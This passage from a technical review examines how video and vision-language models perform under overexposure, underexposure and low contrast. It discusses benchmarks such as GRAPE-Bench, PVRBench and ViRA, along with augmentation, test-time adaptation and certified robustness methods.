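Software first samples frames from the video and shrinks them if necessary to fit the model's input limit. In the tests by He and colleagues, the Qwen models had a limit of about 25 million pixels per video. At two frames per second, a 15-second clip gives 30 frames of up to about 840,000 pixels each. If a video is long enough to reach the maximum of 768 frames, each frame can have only about 33,000 pixels, roughly 181 by 181. Shrinking frames this much can remove faint detail before the model processes them.

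After the vision encoder turns the frames into vectors, a small network converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the vectors and the question as one sequence and scores every possible next piece of text. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, so the margin is the difference between the score of the right letter and that of the highest-scoring wrong one.

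### How language knowledge can hide a visual failure

Changing the exposure alters the vectors computed from the frames but not the words of the question. If the wording already favours the right answer, the model can answer correctly even when the frames provide no useful information.

Suppose a question asks what a car does at a red light, and the margin for the right answer is the sum of a part from the text and a part from the video. Cars usually stop at red lights, so the text contributes 1.5 towards "stops". If this car stops and the video adds 2, the margin is 3.5. Darkening that cuts the video's part to a quarter lowers the margin to 2, so the answer stays right. If the car drives on, the text counts against the right answer and the margin is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. The same darkening lowers it to −1, and the model wrongly answers "stops". A test made up mostly of ordinary events would miss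 this failure.

Saxena and colleagues used their runs without pictures to express each loss as a share of what the picture had added:

relative loss = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture)

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, answered 33.0% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with clean pictures and about 22.2% without any, so the pictures added 10.8 points. Mild darkening, to 70% of the original brightness, lowered its score by 3.7 points, about a third of that gain.

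Qwen3-VL-4B is a more extreme case. The pictures added only 7.1 points to its MMMU-Pro score, and its accuracy rose in about three-quarters of the 133 altered settings. When pictures add so little to a score, a steady score is weak evidence that the model can cope with poor pictures.

### Darkened and low-contrast still images

Mild darkening was among the three most harmful mild changes for Gemma-3-12B on MMMU-Pro, tied with a grid that hides parts of the picture. On MMBench, where answers depend much more on the picture, darkening was not among the model's five most harmful mild changes, so it lowered the score by at most 2.3 points. The MMMU-Pro result may be partly due to chance, because it comes from a few hundred questions and stands out among 378 combinations of model and mild change.

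Most of the models tolerated even severe darkening. Reducing brightness to a tenth lowered the nine main models' average MMBench score by 1.6 points, while a mild blur that imitates frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the blur disrupts the patterns within each patch, whereas darkening leaves shapes and positions intact.

Reducing contrast to a factor of 0.1 was not among the five most harmful severe changes for any of the nine models on MMBench, so it lowered their scores by at most 12.7 points, and Qwen3-VL-30B's by at most 5.7. The action recognition models on Mini Kinetics-C lost more, an average of 19.5 to 28.7 points, even though that average covers factors from 0.5 to 0.1 and so includes milder changes. This is the best evidence that vision-language models cope better with a photometric change, but it compares answering questions about pictures with labeling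 videos.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more robust. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro pictures when it answered directly, and the version that reasons at length scored 50.0%. But across the Qwen models, the share of altered settings that lowered the score by more than 10 points rose from 1.3% with direct answers to 13.2% with long reasoning. This may be because longer reasoning relies more on the picture, so damage to the picture affects more answers.

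### What GRAPE-Bench contains

GRAPE-Bench has a synthetic set and a set of real driving clips. For the synthetic set, He and colleagues wrote 32,523 questions in groups of three and applied one of 12 corruptions to the video for each group. They added simulated rain, snow, night and fog to videos of road accidents. To videos of daily life, they applied overexposure, underexposure, a wet lens, dirty glass, defocus, motion blur, heavy compression and transmission errors. Each corruption has one fixed strength.

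The real set has 572 driving clips and 1,716 questions. The clips show rain (190), night (153), snow (109), fog (100) and other conditions (20). Annotators either wrote the questions themselves or revised an AI model's drafts, and they checked the answers against the video.

Each group contains one question at each of three levels. For one rainy scene, the first question is whether the car with the camera stopped for a red light, the second is how a two-wheeler moved relative to its original lane, and the third is how many vehicles were waiting on the left. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the safety relevance of the real set from 0 to 100, and the hardest questions averaged lowest. The averages were 73.0 for the first level, 64.9 for the second and 51.5 for the third.

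To limit the influence of language knowledge, the researchers' software checked whether a model could answer each synthetic question without the video. The model did not see the answer options either, so the check could miss questions whose options give the answer away. He and colleagues did not publish the models' accuracy with the options but no video, so the remaining influence of language is unknown.

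### Overexposed and underexposed video

Each corruption in the synthetic set has its own questions, so its scores are hard to interpret without the scores for the same questions on clean video. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, scored 84.9% on overexposed daily-life video and 76.6% on simulated night driving, a gap of 8.3 points. On the clean versions it scored 90.1% and 84.2%, a gap of 5.9 points, so most of the original gap came from differences between the videos and questions rather than the corruptions.

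The table gives accuracy in per cent and losses in percentage points. Each clean score is the published score plus the published loss.

| Model | Clean | Overexposed | Loss | Clean | Underexposed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125B) | 90.1 | 84.9 | 5.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 90.5 | 85.8 | 4.7 | 89.5 | 82.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 87.0 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 86.0 | 76.4 | 9.6 |
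| Qwen3.5 (0.8B) | 69.4 | 63.7 | 5.7 | 69.2 | 58.3 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| Ovis2.5 (9B) | 78.6 | 73.6 | 5.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 6.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 77.9 | 71.5 | 6.4 | 77.6 | 62.8 | 14.8 |

The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. Larger models coped slightly better with underexposure, but the differences between models of the same size were much larger. Ovis2.5 lost 6.5 points, the smallest loss of all 23 models, and GLM-4.1V-Thinking lost 14.8, the largest.

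Underexposure lowered every model's score more than overexposure did at the strengths He and colleagues chose. Dirty glass lowered scores by an average of 20.1 points and defocus by 14.1, so exposure was not the worst problem in this set.

Underexposure lowered average accuracy most on the easiest questions, by 11.8 points at the first level, compared with 9.7 at the second and 7.4 at the third. The models already answered fewer of the harder questions correctly, so their accuracy there had less room to fall. Even so, an overall score can understate how often darkness affects simple judgements, such as whether a pedestrian is present.

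### Real driving at night

The researchers tested proprietary models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, on the real set alone, so these models have no scores for overexposure or underexposure. The table gives accuracy at night in per cent. A dash means the researchers did not test the model on the synthetic set.

| Model | Synthetic set, clean | Synthetic night | Real night |
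|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | – | – | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) | – | – | 84.7 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | – | – | 83.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (open) | 84.2 | 76.6 | 82.4 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32B (open) | 76.1 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B (open) | 78.6 | 72.1 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 (proprietary) | – | – | 77.3 |
| Gemma 4, 31B (open) | 79.9 | 74.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (proprietary) | – | – | 61.4 |

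With 459 questions about night clips, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The models' ranking also depends on the type of question. Kimi K3 did slightly better than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall, but on the basic first-level questions it scored 84.3% and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 90.8%.

These scores cannot separate the effect of darkness from other differences between the clips, because there are no daylight versions of the same drives. Kimi K3 scored 93.0% in real fog and 83.9% at night, and every other model in the table also scored higher in fog. Fog hides distant objects, so the higher scores are probably due to easier scenes or questions in the fog clips.

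### Why do rankings reverse on real footage?

Gemma 4 beat Cosmos-Reason2, an Nvidia model for reasoning about the physical world, by about 7 points on synthetic night videos but trailed it by 7 points on real ones. Their order also reversed between synthetic and real videos of rain, snow and fog.

Nearly 4 points of Gemma's 7-point lead were already present on the clean versions of the synthetic videos, and only the other 3 came from its smaller loss at night. The models therefore differed in how well they answered these particular questions, even in good light. Another possible explanation is that the simulation omits an effect of real darkness on the picture that Cosmos-Reason2 handles better.

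The two sets differ in much more than how realistic the darkness is. The synthetic videos show accidents and come with software-generated questions, while the real clips mostly show other kinds of driving and come with questions that annotators finalised. He and colleagues therefore attribute the reversal to a broader shift between the sets. Filming the same route by day and by night and asking the same questions would better isolate the effect of light, although traffic would still vary.

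### Does training on synthetic corruptions help on real footage?

He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about the corrupted synthetic videos. They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained small additions to the language model to produce the letter of the correct answer. Accuracy on the real clips rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three training runs. It rose from 77.3% to 81.8% at night, and also rose in rain, snow and fog.

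The researchers also trained the model to write a short explanation before its answer, which gave 78.1% accuracy. They then added a second stage, in which a copy of the model, given the clean video and the right answer, graded each word that the model being trained wrote about the corrupted video. That raised accuracy to 80.4%, still slightly below the simpler method.

More training on the synthetic videos could lower accuracy on real ones. With a high learning rate, extending training from half a pass through the questions to two passes raised accuracy on held-out synthetic questions from 85.7% to 87.4%. Accuracy on the real clips fell from 77.8% to 75.0%, below the untrained model's score. With a much lower learning rate, two passes gave almost the same synthetic accuracy, 87.3%, but 81.8% on real clips, so synthetic accuracy alone would not have shown which model did better on real clips.

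The model may have improved because it practised answering thousands of similar questions, many of them about traffic, rather than because it learned to cope with bad visibility. Scores rose most on the hardest questions, from 69.9% to 75.4%, although corruption had lowered scores least at that level. Training another copy on the clean versions of the same videos would separate the two effects, but He and colleagues report no such run.

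### Lighting changes in PVRBench

Some models had larger losses on an earlier test, PVRBench, introduced in *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026). It has more than 9,000 videos and about 52,000 questions, mostly about drone flights over cities and the layout of rooms. Its lighting category combines dusk, night, overexposure and shadow, and its other categories are camera movement, weather, and objects that block the view.

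The table gives accuracy in per cent and the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Clean | Altered lighting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (proprietary) | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 59 | 54 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (proprietary) | 53 | 45 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B (open) | 57 | 48 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B (open) | 51 | 35 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B (open) | 46 | 31 | 15 |

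The clean figure is one average for the whole test, so the differences are approximate. The differences also combine the effects of uniform changes and shadows that cover only part of the frame. For most of these models, lighting lowered scores less than blocked views did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 28% when objects blocked the view.

He, Boo and Yoon report that accuracy fell by up to 35% of its original value. This largest drop was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which fell 18 points, from 51% to an average of 33% over the four categories.

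### When only some frames are bad

Bad exposure often affects only part of a video, for example when a car leaves a tunnel. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ViRA*, using 16 frames per video and ten corruptions, including underexposure, overexposure and low-light noise. They corrupted all 16 frames, eight consecutive frames, or four blocks of four frames with a different corruption in each block.

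The researchers also built a repair system called ViRA. The model receives the frames, the question and a description of the available repair tools. It either answers at once or lists which tools to use on which frames. One tool brightens underexposed frames, another increases local contrast and a third removes haze. After the tools run, the model answers from the repaired video. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, in per cent, on three sets of questions with and without ViRA.

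| Questions | Method | Clean | All frames | Half the frames | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, short videos | Direct | 71.8 | 57.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 |
| | ViRA | 74.4 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 64.4 |
| STAR | Direct | 69.0 | 47.7 | 65.9 | 53.4 |
| | ViRA | 71.2 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 57.6 |
| NExT-QA | Direct | 81.8 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 71.4 |
| | ViRA | 83.4 | 75.1 | 81.9 | 78.7 |

Without repair, corrupting half the frames lowered scores by 3 to 4 points, less than a third of the drop from corrupting all of them. The clean half often contains enough information to answer the question. Spreading four different corruptions across blocks of the video also did less harm than using one throughout, probably because at least one block often remained clear enough. These results are averages over all ten corruptions, and Gao and colleagues show separate results for exposure only in a chart, without exact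 values.

GPT-5.4, the stronger model, fell from 69.9% to 47.6% on STAR when all frames were corrupted, about the same loss as Qwen3.5-9B.

### How much does the repair help?

Gao and colleagues built ViRA's training examples from the model's own answers. They gave it a corrupted video and asked each question twice, changing the order of the options. If both answers were right, they used the example to train the model to answer directly. If both were wrong, they applied the matching repair tool and asked twice more. If both answers were then right, they used the example to train the model to use that tool. They discarded all other cases.

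When all frames were corrupted, ViRA raised accuracy by 4.7 points on short Video-MME videos, 4.9 on STAR and 9.5 on NExT-QA. But it also raised accuracy on clean videos, by 1.6 to 2.6 points. With ViRA, accuracy was still 11.8 points lower on corrupted Video-MME videos than on clean ones, compared with 13.9 points lower without it. The drop shrank from 21.3 to 18.6 points on STAR and from 16.2 to 8.3 on NExT-QA. ViRA therefore removed only a small part of the loss on Video-MME and STAR. The larger gain on NExT-QA may be partly due to the training examples, which came from other questions in that collection.

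Gao and colleagues suggest that ViRA helps on clean videos because even these contain some blur, darkness or compression damage. The different instructions or the second pass over the frames might also help. Testing a version that processed unrepaired frames twice would show how much the tools contribute.

On 253 real driving clips, ViRA raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 78.7% to 81.2% and that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 74.4% to 75.6%. Without the special training, the same repair system lowered the models' scores by 0.6 and 1.8 points. Choosing the wrong repair can reduce accuracy, as it can when brightening dark action videos. The clips come from the same driving collections as those in GRAPE-Bench, so they are not an independent sample of roads and cameras. ViRA also increases the average time per question on fully corrupted video from 2.65 to 7.06 seconds.

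### Can these losses be compared with those for action labels?

Overexposure reduced the average accuracy of the 23 models in GRAPE-Bench from 81.6% to 75.9%, a loss of 7% of their clean accuracy. TimeSformer, the most robust action recognition model tested on Mini Kinetics-C, lost about the same share on brightened videos. This similarity may be a coincidence, because the two tests use different videos and brighten them by different amounts.

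Guessing also makes losses on multiple-choice questions look smaller. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

Under this assumption, a fall in accuracy from 90.1% to 84.9% means that k, the share of questions the model can work out, fell from 86.8% to 79.9%. That is a drop of 6.9 points, compared with 5.2 points in accuracy. With 200 action classes, guessing adds at most half a point to accuracy.

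The options also help because a letter has to score higher than only three others, while an action label on Mini Kinetics-C has to score higher than 199, including some for very similar actions. A model that can no longer tell nodding from head-shaking in a dark clip can still answer correctly if only one of them is among the options. But many of the questions require counting or following several vehicles, which is harder than naming an action.

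A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same action clips at the same brightness and contrast levels, and make the vision-language model choose from the full list of action names. It should also include a run without the video, to measure how many answers come from language alone.

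## Which training methods and safeguards reduce the errors?

Training a video model on altered footage reduces its errors on footage altered in the same way. But if the model trains only on altered footage, its accuracy on ordinary video can fall sharply. Adjusting trained models while they run recovered roughly 30% to 70% of the accuracy that two networks lost at very low contrast. Simpler versions of this method made results worse when similar videos arrived together. Researchers can prove that a model's label will stay the same across a range of brightness and contrast changes, but mostly for still images.

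### Training only on low-contrast video

Yi and colleagues trained copies of a 3D ResNet-18 on 40 Kinetics classes. They trained each copy on videos with one type of corruption at severity 3 (for contrast, a factor of 0.3) and tested it on clean videos and on all 12 corruptions at all five severities. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training videos | Clean | Reduced contrast | Increased brightness | Fog | Average of 12 corruptions |
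|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.9 | 54.0 | 70.0 | 39.0 | 65.8 |
| Reduced contrast | 49.6 | 67.1 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 47.5 |
| Increased brightness | 71.2 | 48.7 | 74.3 | 33.2 | 59.8 |
| Fog | 41.6 | 52.5 | 34.8 | 55.7 | 41.8 |

Training at low contrast gained 13.1 percentage points on low-contrast video and lost 29.3 on clean video. If a share p of a camera's footage resembles the low-contrast test and the rest is clean, this training helps only when

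13.1 × p > 29.3 × (1 − p)

The share p must therefore exceed 69%. An operator could instead keep both networks and choose between them by measuring each clip's contrast. One of the low-light networks similarly selects a correction by measuring brightness.

Yi and colleagues describe corrupting each training video and do not mention mixing in clean ones, so the contrast-trained network was probably never trained on videos at normal contrast, which is 3.3 times the contrast of its training videos. A network trained only on low-contrast videos can fail on normal ones, just as the two-class example fails when c exceeds 2. The averages stored in the network's batch normalisation layers also come from low-contrast videos.

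The relative score, rPC, does not show this damage because it divides by clean accuracy, so a lower clean accuracy raises the score. rPC is 83.4% for the network trained on clean videos, 95.8% for the one trained at low contrast and 100.5% for the one trained in fog, which has the worst clean accuracy.

### Why did training with noise make low contrast worse?

In a separate experiment on all 200 classes of Mini Kinetics, Yi and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the training videos. Training with the stronger noise lowered accuracy at low contrast from 43.0% to 16.9% but raised accuracy under shot noise from 47.7% to 60.7%.

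They suggest that noise that differs in every frame adds false information about movement. A second explanation is that the network learns to ignore faint differences between pixels because they are mostly noise in its training videos. The stronger noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about 51 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At c = 0.1, an edge of 120 levels shrinks to 12, well below that noise.

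The losses fit the second explanation better. Accuracy fell by 26.1 points at low contrast and 26.5 in fog, both of which make edges fainter. It fell by only 7.7 points on brightened video, about the same as the 8.4-point drop on clean video.

### Random brightness and contrast augmentation

Augmentation usually means making a different small change to each training clip every time the network receives it. For example, the software might randomly pick a brightness shift b between −40 and 40 and a contrast factor c between 0.6 and 1.4, then apply both to every frame in the clip. The network then learns from many settings around the original, including some very close to it.

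Yi and colleagues did not test this. Their standard training varied only the cropping of frames. They conclude that training on noise or corruption degrades video models, but their experiments support that conclusion only for training on one strong setting.

Other results suggest that training on a mix of conditions helps. In the fog experiments, adding clear videos to the foggy training set improved recognition in fog, but it also doubled the number of training videos. Fine-tuning on GRAPE-Bench's mix of corruptions improved answers about real driving, though the improvement may have come only from practice with similar questions.

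A narrow range of b and c leaves out conditions that the camera will produce, while a very wide one includes videos in which clipping has erased the action, so the network has no basis for classifying them. Using the same b for every frame of a video doesn't train the network to handle flicker. Drawing a new b for each frame would, but it might also train the network to ignore real changes of light.

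### Learning from differences between frames

Another approach trains a model to rely more on movement. Xiao, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Temporal Gradient for Semi-supervised Action Recognition*, used the temporal gradient, which is the difference between two nearby frames:

TG = frame at time t − frame at time t + n

A constant brightness offset cancels in this difference unless pixels clip, while lower contrast shrinks it.

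The researchers used UCF101, a set of 13,320 videos in 101 classes, and gave the networks labels for only 20% of the training videos. Accuracy was 52.9% with ordinary frames and 68.3% with differences between neighbouring frames. Differences between frames seven apart, which contain more of the background when the camera moves, gave 67.3%.

The final method trains two copies of a 3D ResNet-18 together. A "teacher" receives the differences and a "student" receives ordinary frames:

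1. Both networks label a lightly altered version of each unlabelled clip, and the software averages their probabilities. If the highest average is at least 0.3, that class becomes the clip's provisional label.
2. Both networks learn to give this label to a strongly altered version of the clip.
3. At four depths in the network, a penalty pulls the student's features towards the teacher's. The penalty does not change the teacher, because letting it do so reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 60.0%.
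4. A further penalty makes the two networks' features more similar for the same video than for different videos.

After training, only the student is needed, so the method adds no computing cost in use. The baseline uses provisional labels and strong alterations, but has no teacher. Xiao and colleagues tested both models on altered videos, with these results in per cent and percentage points:

| Test videos | Baseline | Loss | With temporal gradients | Loss |
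|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54.1 | – | 76.1 | – |
| Random contrast changes | 53.1 | 1.0 | 75.3 | 0.8 |
| Random brightness changes | 52.2 | 1.9 | 75.2 | 0.9 |
| Colour removed | 26.1 | 28.0 | 61.5 | 14.6 |

The contrast result is weak evidence of extra robustness. The two models' drops in accuracy differ by only 0.2 points, or about eight of the roughly 3,800 test videos. The contrast changes were probably mild, since even the baseline's accuracy fell by only 1 point. Both models had also been trained with strong alterations that could include contrast changes.

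The models differ much more clearly when colour is removed. The baseline lost 52% of its accuracy and the new model lost 19%. But the new model was also more accurate on unaltered video, at 76%, which is 22 points above the baseline. Its smaller loss may therefore come from larger margins in general, whether or not it relies more on movement. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the baseline more labels until it also reached 76%, then removing the colour.

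The student network still receives ordinary frames, so a brightness offset does not cancel out in its input. It can only learn features that depend less on brightness. If a network received the differences between frames directly, the offset would cancel out, but the network would have no protection against flicker. Xiao and colleagues did not test changes that vary over time.

The gain in clean accuracy was also much smaller on a larger dataset. With labels for 10% of Kinetics-400, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 43.8%.

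### Learned models of natural variation

A formula such as x + b leaves out much of what happens when the light changes. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, instead trained a network to imitate the change. This network, G, takes a picture x and a setting δ and produces the same scene under different conditions:

x′ = G(x, δ)

G learns from two collections of unlabelled pictures, for example bright ones and dark ones, which do not need to show the same scenes. Robey and colleagues mostly used an existing system, MUNIT, which encodes a picture's content separately from its style. Keeping the content and varying the style gives many dark versions of one bright picture.

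They then trained a classifier on the original pictures and on versions produced by G. In one variant, MRT, the software tries several random settings for each batch of pictures and keeps those with the highest classification loss. The training objective is

loss on the hardest versions found + λ × loss on the original pictures

where λ sets the weight of the original pictures. This second term gives the classifier the unaltered examples that the contrast-trained video network apparently lacked.

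In the traffic-sign experiment, Robey and colleagues trained G to darken pictures from GTSRB, a collection of German road signs. They then used G to train a classifier on bright pictures from a different collection, CURE-TSR, and tested the classifier on dark ones. Its accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 47.6% after ordinary training. Adversarial training against small additive changes did not help, with an accuracy of 43.6%.

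Other experiments used unlabelled pictures from both conditions within a single dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The figures are percentage accuracy under the condition missing from the labelled training pictures.

| Dataset and change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, low to high brightness | 30.5 | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 74.3 |
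| GTSRB, low to high brightness | 40.3 | 34.7 | 50.4 |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 68.4 |

The method can also combine two learned changes by applying one after the other. On ImageNet pictures with both higher brightness and lower contrast, this raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9%. The classifier was trained with each change but without real examples of the two together.

These gains are large, but the traffic-sign test does not show that a learned model is better than simple augmentation, because it did not include a classifier trained with random offsets or gamma curves. Robey and colleagues compared their method with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of a picture, on 50 ImageNet classes. AugMix scored 0.56% on brightened pictures, below the 2% expected from guessing, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

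All these experiments use still images. In video, G would have to keep the lighting consistent from frame to frame. If it used a new δ for each frame, it would add flicker.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on the unlabelled footage it receives in use, rather than preparing it in advance for every condition. The simplest version replaces the averages stored in batch normalisation layers with averages computed from the new footage.

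In the earlier example, the stored mean was 4 and the standard deviation 2, so halving a value from 8 to 4 reduced the layer's output from 2 to 0. If the contrast change has halved the feature throughout the new footage, its mean is now 2 and its standard deviation 1. With these statistics, the value of 4 becomes (4 − 2) ÷ 1 = 2, which is the original output.

Lin, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition*, went further with a method called ViTTA, which also changes the network's weights. It keeps running estimates of the mean and variance of features in the later half of the network. For each new video, it updates them as

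new estimate = 0.1 × value from this video + 0.9 × old estimate

ViTTA then adjusts all the weights slightly to bring these estimates closer to the values from the training videos. It also samples two sets of frames from each video and penalises differences between the two predictions, since both sets show the same action.

Lin and colleagues tested the convolutional network TANet and the transformer Video Swin at the most severe contrast level, a factor of 0.1 in Yi and colleagues' benchmark. Video Swin has no batch normalisation statistics to replace. The figures are accuracy percentages.

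| Network and dataset | Clean video | Low contrast, no adaptation | New normalisation statistics | ViTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANet, UCF101 | 96.7 | 62.7 | 75.3 | 86.8 |
| TANet, Something-Something v2 | 60.0 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 42.1 |
| TANet, Kinetics-400 | 71.6 | 25.7 | 28.2 | 46.8 |
| Video Swin, UCF101 | 97.3 | 81.6 | – | 86.9 |
| Video Swin, Something-Something v2 | 66.4 | 45.8 | – | 53.2 |
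| Video Swin, Kinetics-400 | 75.3 | 45.8 | – | 54.5 |

On Kinetics-400, ViTTA recovered 46% of the accuracy that TANet had lost and 29% of what Video Swin had lost. Updating only the normalisation statistics helped on UCF101 but had almost no effect on the two larger datasets. Lin and colleagues did not test brightness changes.

These results come from processing eight videos at a time. DUA, which updates the normalisation statistics after each video, reduced TANet's accuracy on low-contrast UCF101 videos from 62.7% to 30.6%. One video is a small sample, and at very low contrast an error in the estimated spread can greatly change the normalised values.

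ViTTA needs the training statistics but not the training videos. If those statistics are missing, the averages stored in the batch normalisation layers can replace them. On UCF101, this substitution reduced TANet's average accuracy over 12 corruptions from 78.2% to 73.2%, still far above the 51.4% without adaptation.

### When the content of the stream changes

Adaptation does not distinguish feature changes caused by lighting from those caused by what people are doing. For example, a feature that responds to wheels might have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training videos. If a camera then records a cycle race and the mean rises to 8, the new normalisation statistics turn a typical wheel response of 8 into 0 instead of 2, which removes correct evidence of wheels.

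Lin and colleagues tested this risk by sorting the videos by class, so that TANet received many examples of one action in a row. In another test, they applied a randomly chosen corruption, or none, to each video. The table shows average accuracy on UCF101, in per cent, when the methods processed one video at a time.

| Stream | No adaptation | New normalisation statistics | DUA | ViTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
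| Same corruption throughout, actions mixed | 51.4 | 51.6 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Random corruption for each video | 55.4 | 33.3 | 41.9 | 66.9 |
| Same corruption throughout, sorted by action | 51.4 | 17.1 | 24.8 | 71.4 |

Replacing the statistics cut accuracy to a third of its original level on the sorted stream. On Kinetics-400, accuracy fell further, from 37.2% to 8.7%. ViTTA improved accuracy in every comparison, but by less when the corruption kept changing. Its gain was only 0.2 points for Video Swin on Kinetics-400 with random corruptions.

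Footage from a fixed camera resembles the sorted stream more than the mixed one, because it shows the same place and often the same activities for hours. Tests on shuffled videos can therefore make adaptation look safer than it is.

Adaptation also takes time. After a sudden change of light, older videos make up 0.9ⁿ of ViTTA's running estimate after n new videos. That share falls below 10% after 22 videos, which is nearly four minutes of ten-second clips. The weights adapt more slowly, and accuracy kept rising over roughly the first 1,000 videos. In a test that switched Gaussian noise on and off about every 500 videos, ViTTA still returned to its original accuracy in the clean periods.

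An operator can limit the risk by keeping an unchanged copy of the model and comparing its labels with the adapted model's on clean footage. If the adapted model does worse, the operator can reset it.

Adaptation research now includes models that connect video with language. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses action recognition. In *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues studied models that match videos with written descriptions. They tested 12 alterations, including fog but not brightness or contrast. When they corrupted the videos, a few descriptions matched a disproportionate number of them, much as a classifier falls back on a default class. Their method lowers the scores of descriptions that have recently matched too many videos. If a camera mostly records one activity, this might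 also lower the score of the right description.

### Certifying a range of brightness and contrast

Training and adaptation can make errors rarer, but they don't guarantee that the label for any particular clip will stay the same. A verification certificate proves that a given model assigns a given clip the same label for every brightness b and contrast c in a stated range, but not that the label is correct.

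For the two-class model, the proof is short. If W is the sum of the weights and no pixel clips, then

margin = m + c·s + b·W

With one of the earlier three-pixel models, this is −1 + 2c + 0.02b. Suppose c can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2 and b anything from −20 to 20. These limits form a rectangle with four corners:

| Contrast factor | Brightness offset | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −20 | 0.2 |
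| 0.8 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | −20 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 1.8 |

The margin changes linearly with b and with c, so its lowest value must be at a corner of the rectangle. The margin is positive at all four corners, which proves the label correct over the whole rectangle. If b could fall to −40, the margin at c = 0.8 would be −0.2 and the proof would fail. With 400 classes, the same check needs four corners for each of the 399 wrong classes.

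This argument fails when pixel values are clipped at 255, because the label can be right at both ends of the brightness range and wrong in between. For example, two pixels with values 200 and 100, weights −0.02 and 0.01, and a bias of 3.4 give a margin of 0.4 at b = 0. As b rises, the margin falls until the first pixel reaches 255 at b = 55, where the margin is −0.15 and the label is wrong. After that, only the second pixel gets brighter, and the margin rises back to 0.4 at b = 110.

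### Methods for deep networks

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a million evenly spaced tests leave gaps in a continuous range.

If a video's pixel values are whole numbers and the software rounds the adjusted values before the model receives them, brightness offsets from −40 to 40 produce only 81 different versions of a clip. Running the model on all 81 proves whether any offset in that range causes an error on that clip. Contrast changes also produce a limited number of rounded versions, but far more than brightness offsets do, and combining the two multiplies the total.

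To cover a continuous range, Mohapatra and colleagues place the brightness and contrast change inside the network as extra layers, a method they call Semantify-NN. On a scale from 0 to 1, their change is

z = (1 + ε_c)·x + ε_b

x′ = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

The second line clips the value, so z = 1.3 becomes 1.3 − 0.3 = 1. The contrast factor here multiplies the pixel value itself.

An existing verification program then holds the picture fixed, takes the two settings, ε_b and ε_c, as inputs, and calculates lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer. If the lower limit on the margin is above zero, no setting in the range can change the label. If it is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the limits are wider than the range of values the network can produce.

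Varying only two settings, brightness and contrast, allows much larger ranges to be proved than the older approach of letting every pixel change independently by up to the same amount. The older approach covers uniform brightening, but also every adversarial pattern within the limit, so its provable range is tiny. On small images of digits, objects and traffic signs, Semantify-NN proved ranges about 100 to 1,000 times larger. Dividing the range into smaller parts and checking each one extended them to between two and four times that size.

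DeepG produces the same kind of proof in a different way. It constructs a simple region that contains every picture the change can produce, along with some that it cannot, and a verifier then checks the whole region (*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2020). According to Mohapatra and colleagues, DeepG covers brightness and contrast as well as movements such as rotation. Its successor, Super-DeepG, is faster and more precise, but Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues developed it for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation (*Certified geometric robustness*, 2026).

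*TSS* reaches larger networks by changing the classifier. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a picture and chooses the class with the highest average probability. A small extra change shifts the random settings only slightly, so it can change that average only by a limited amount. If the random brightness offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the label is safe for any further offset smaller than

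(σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

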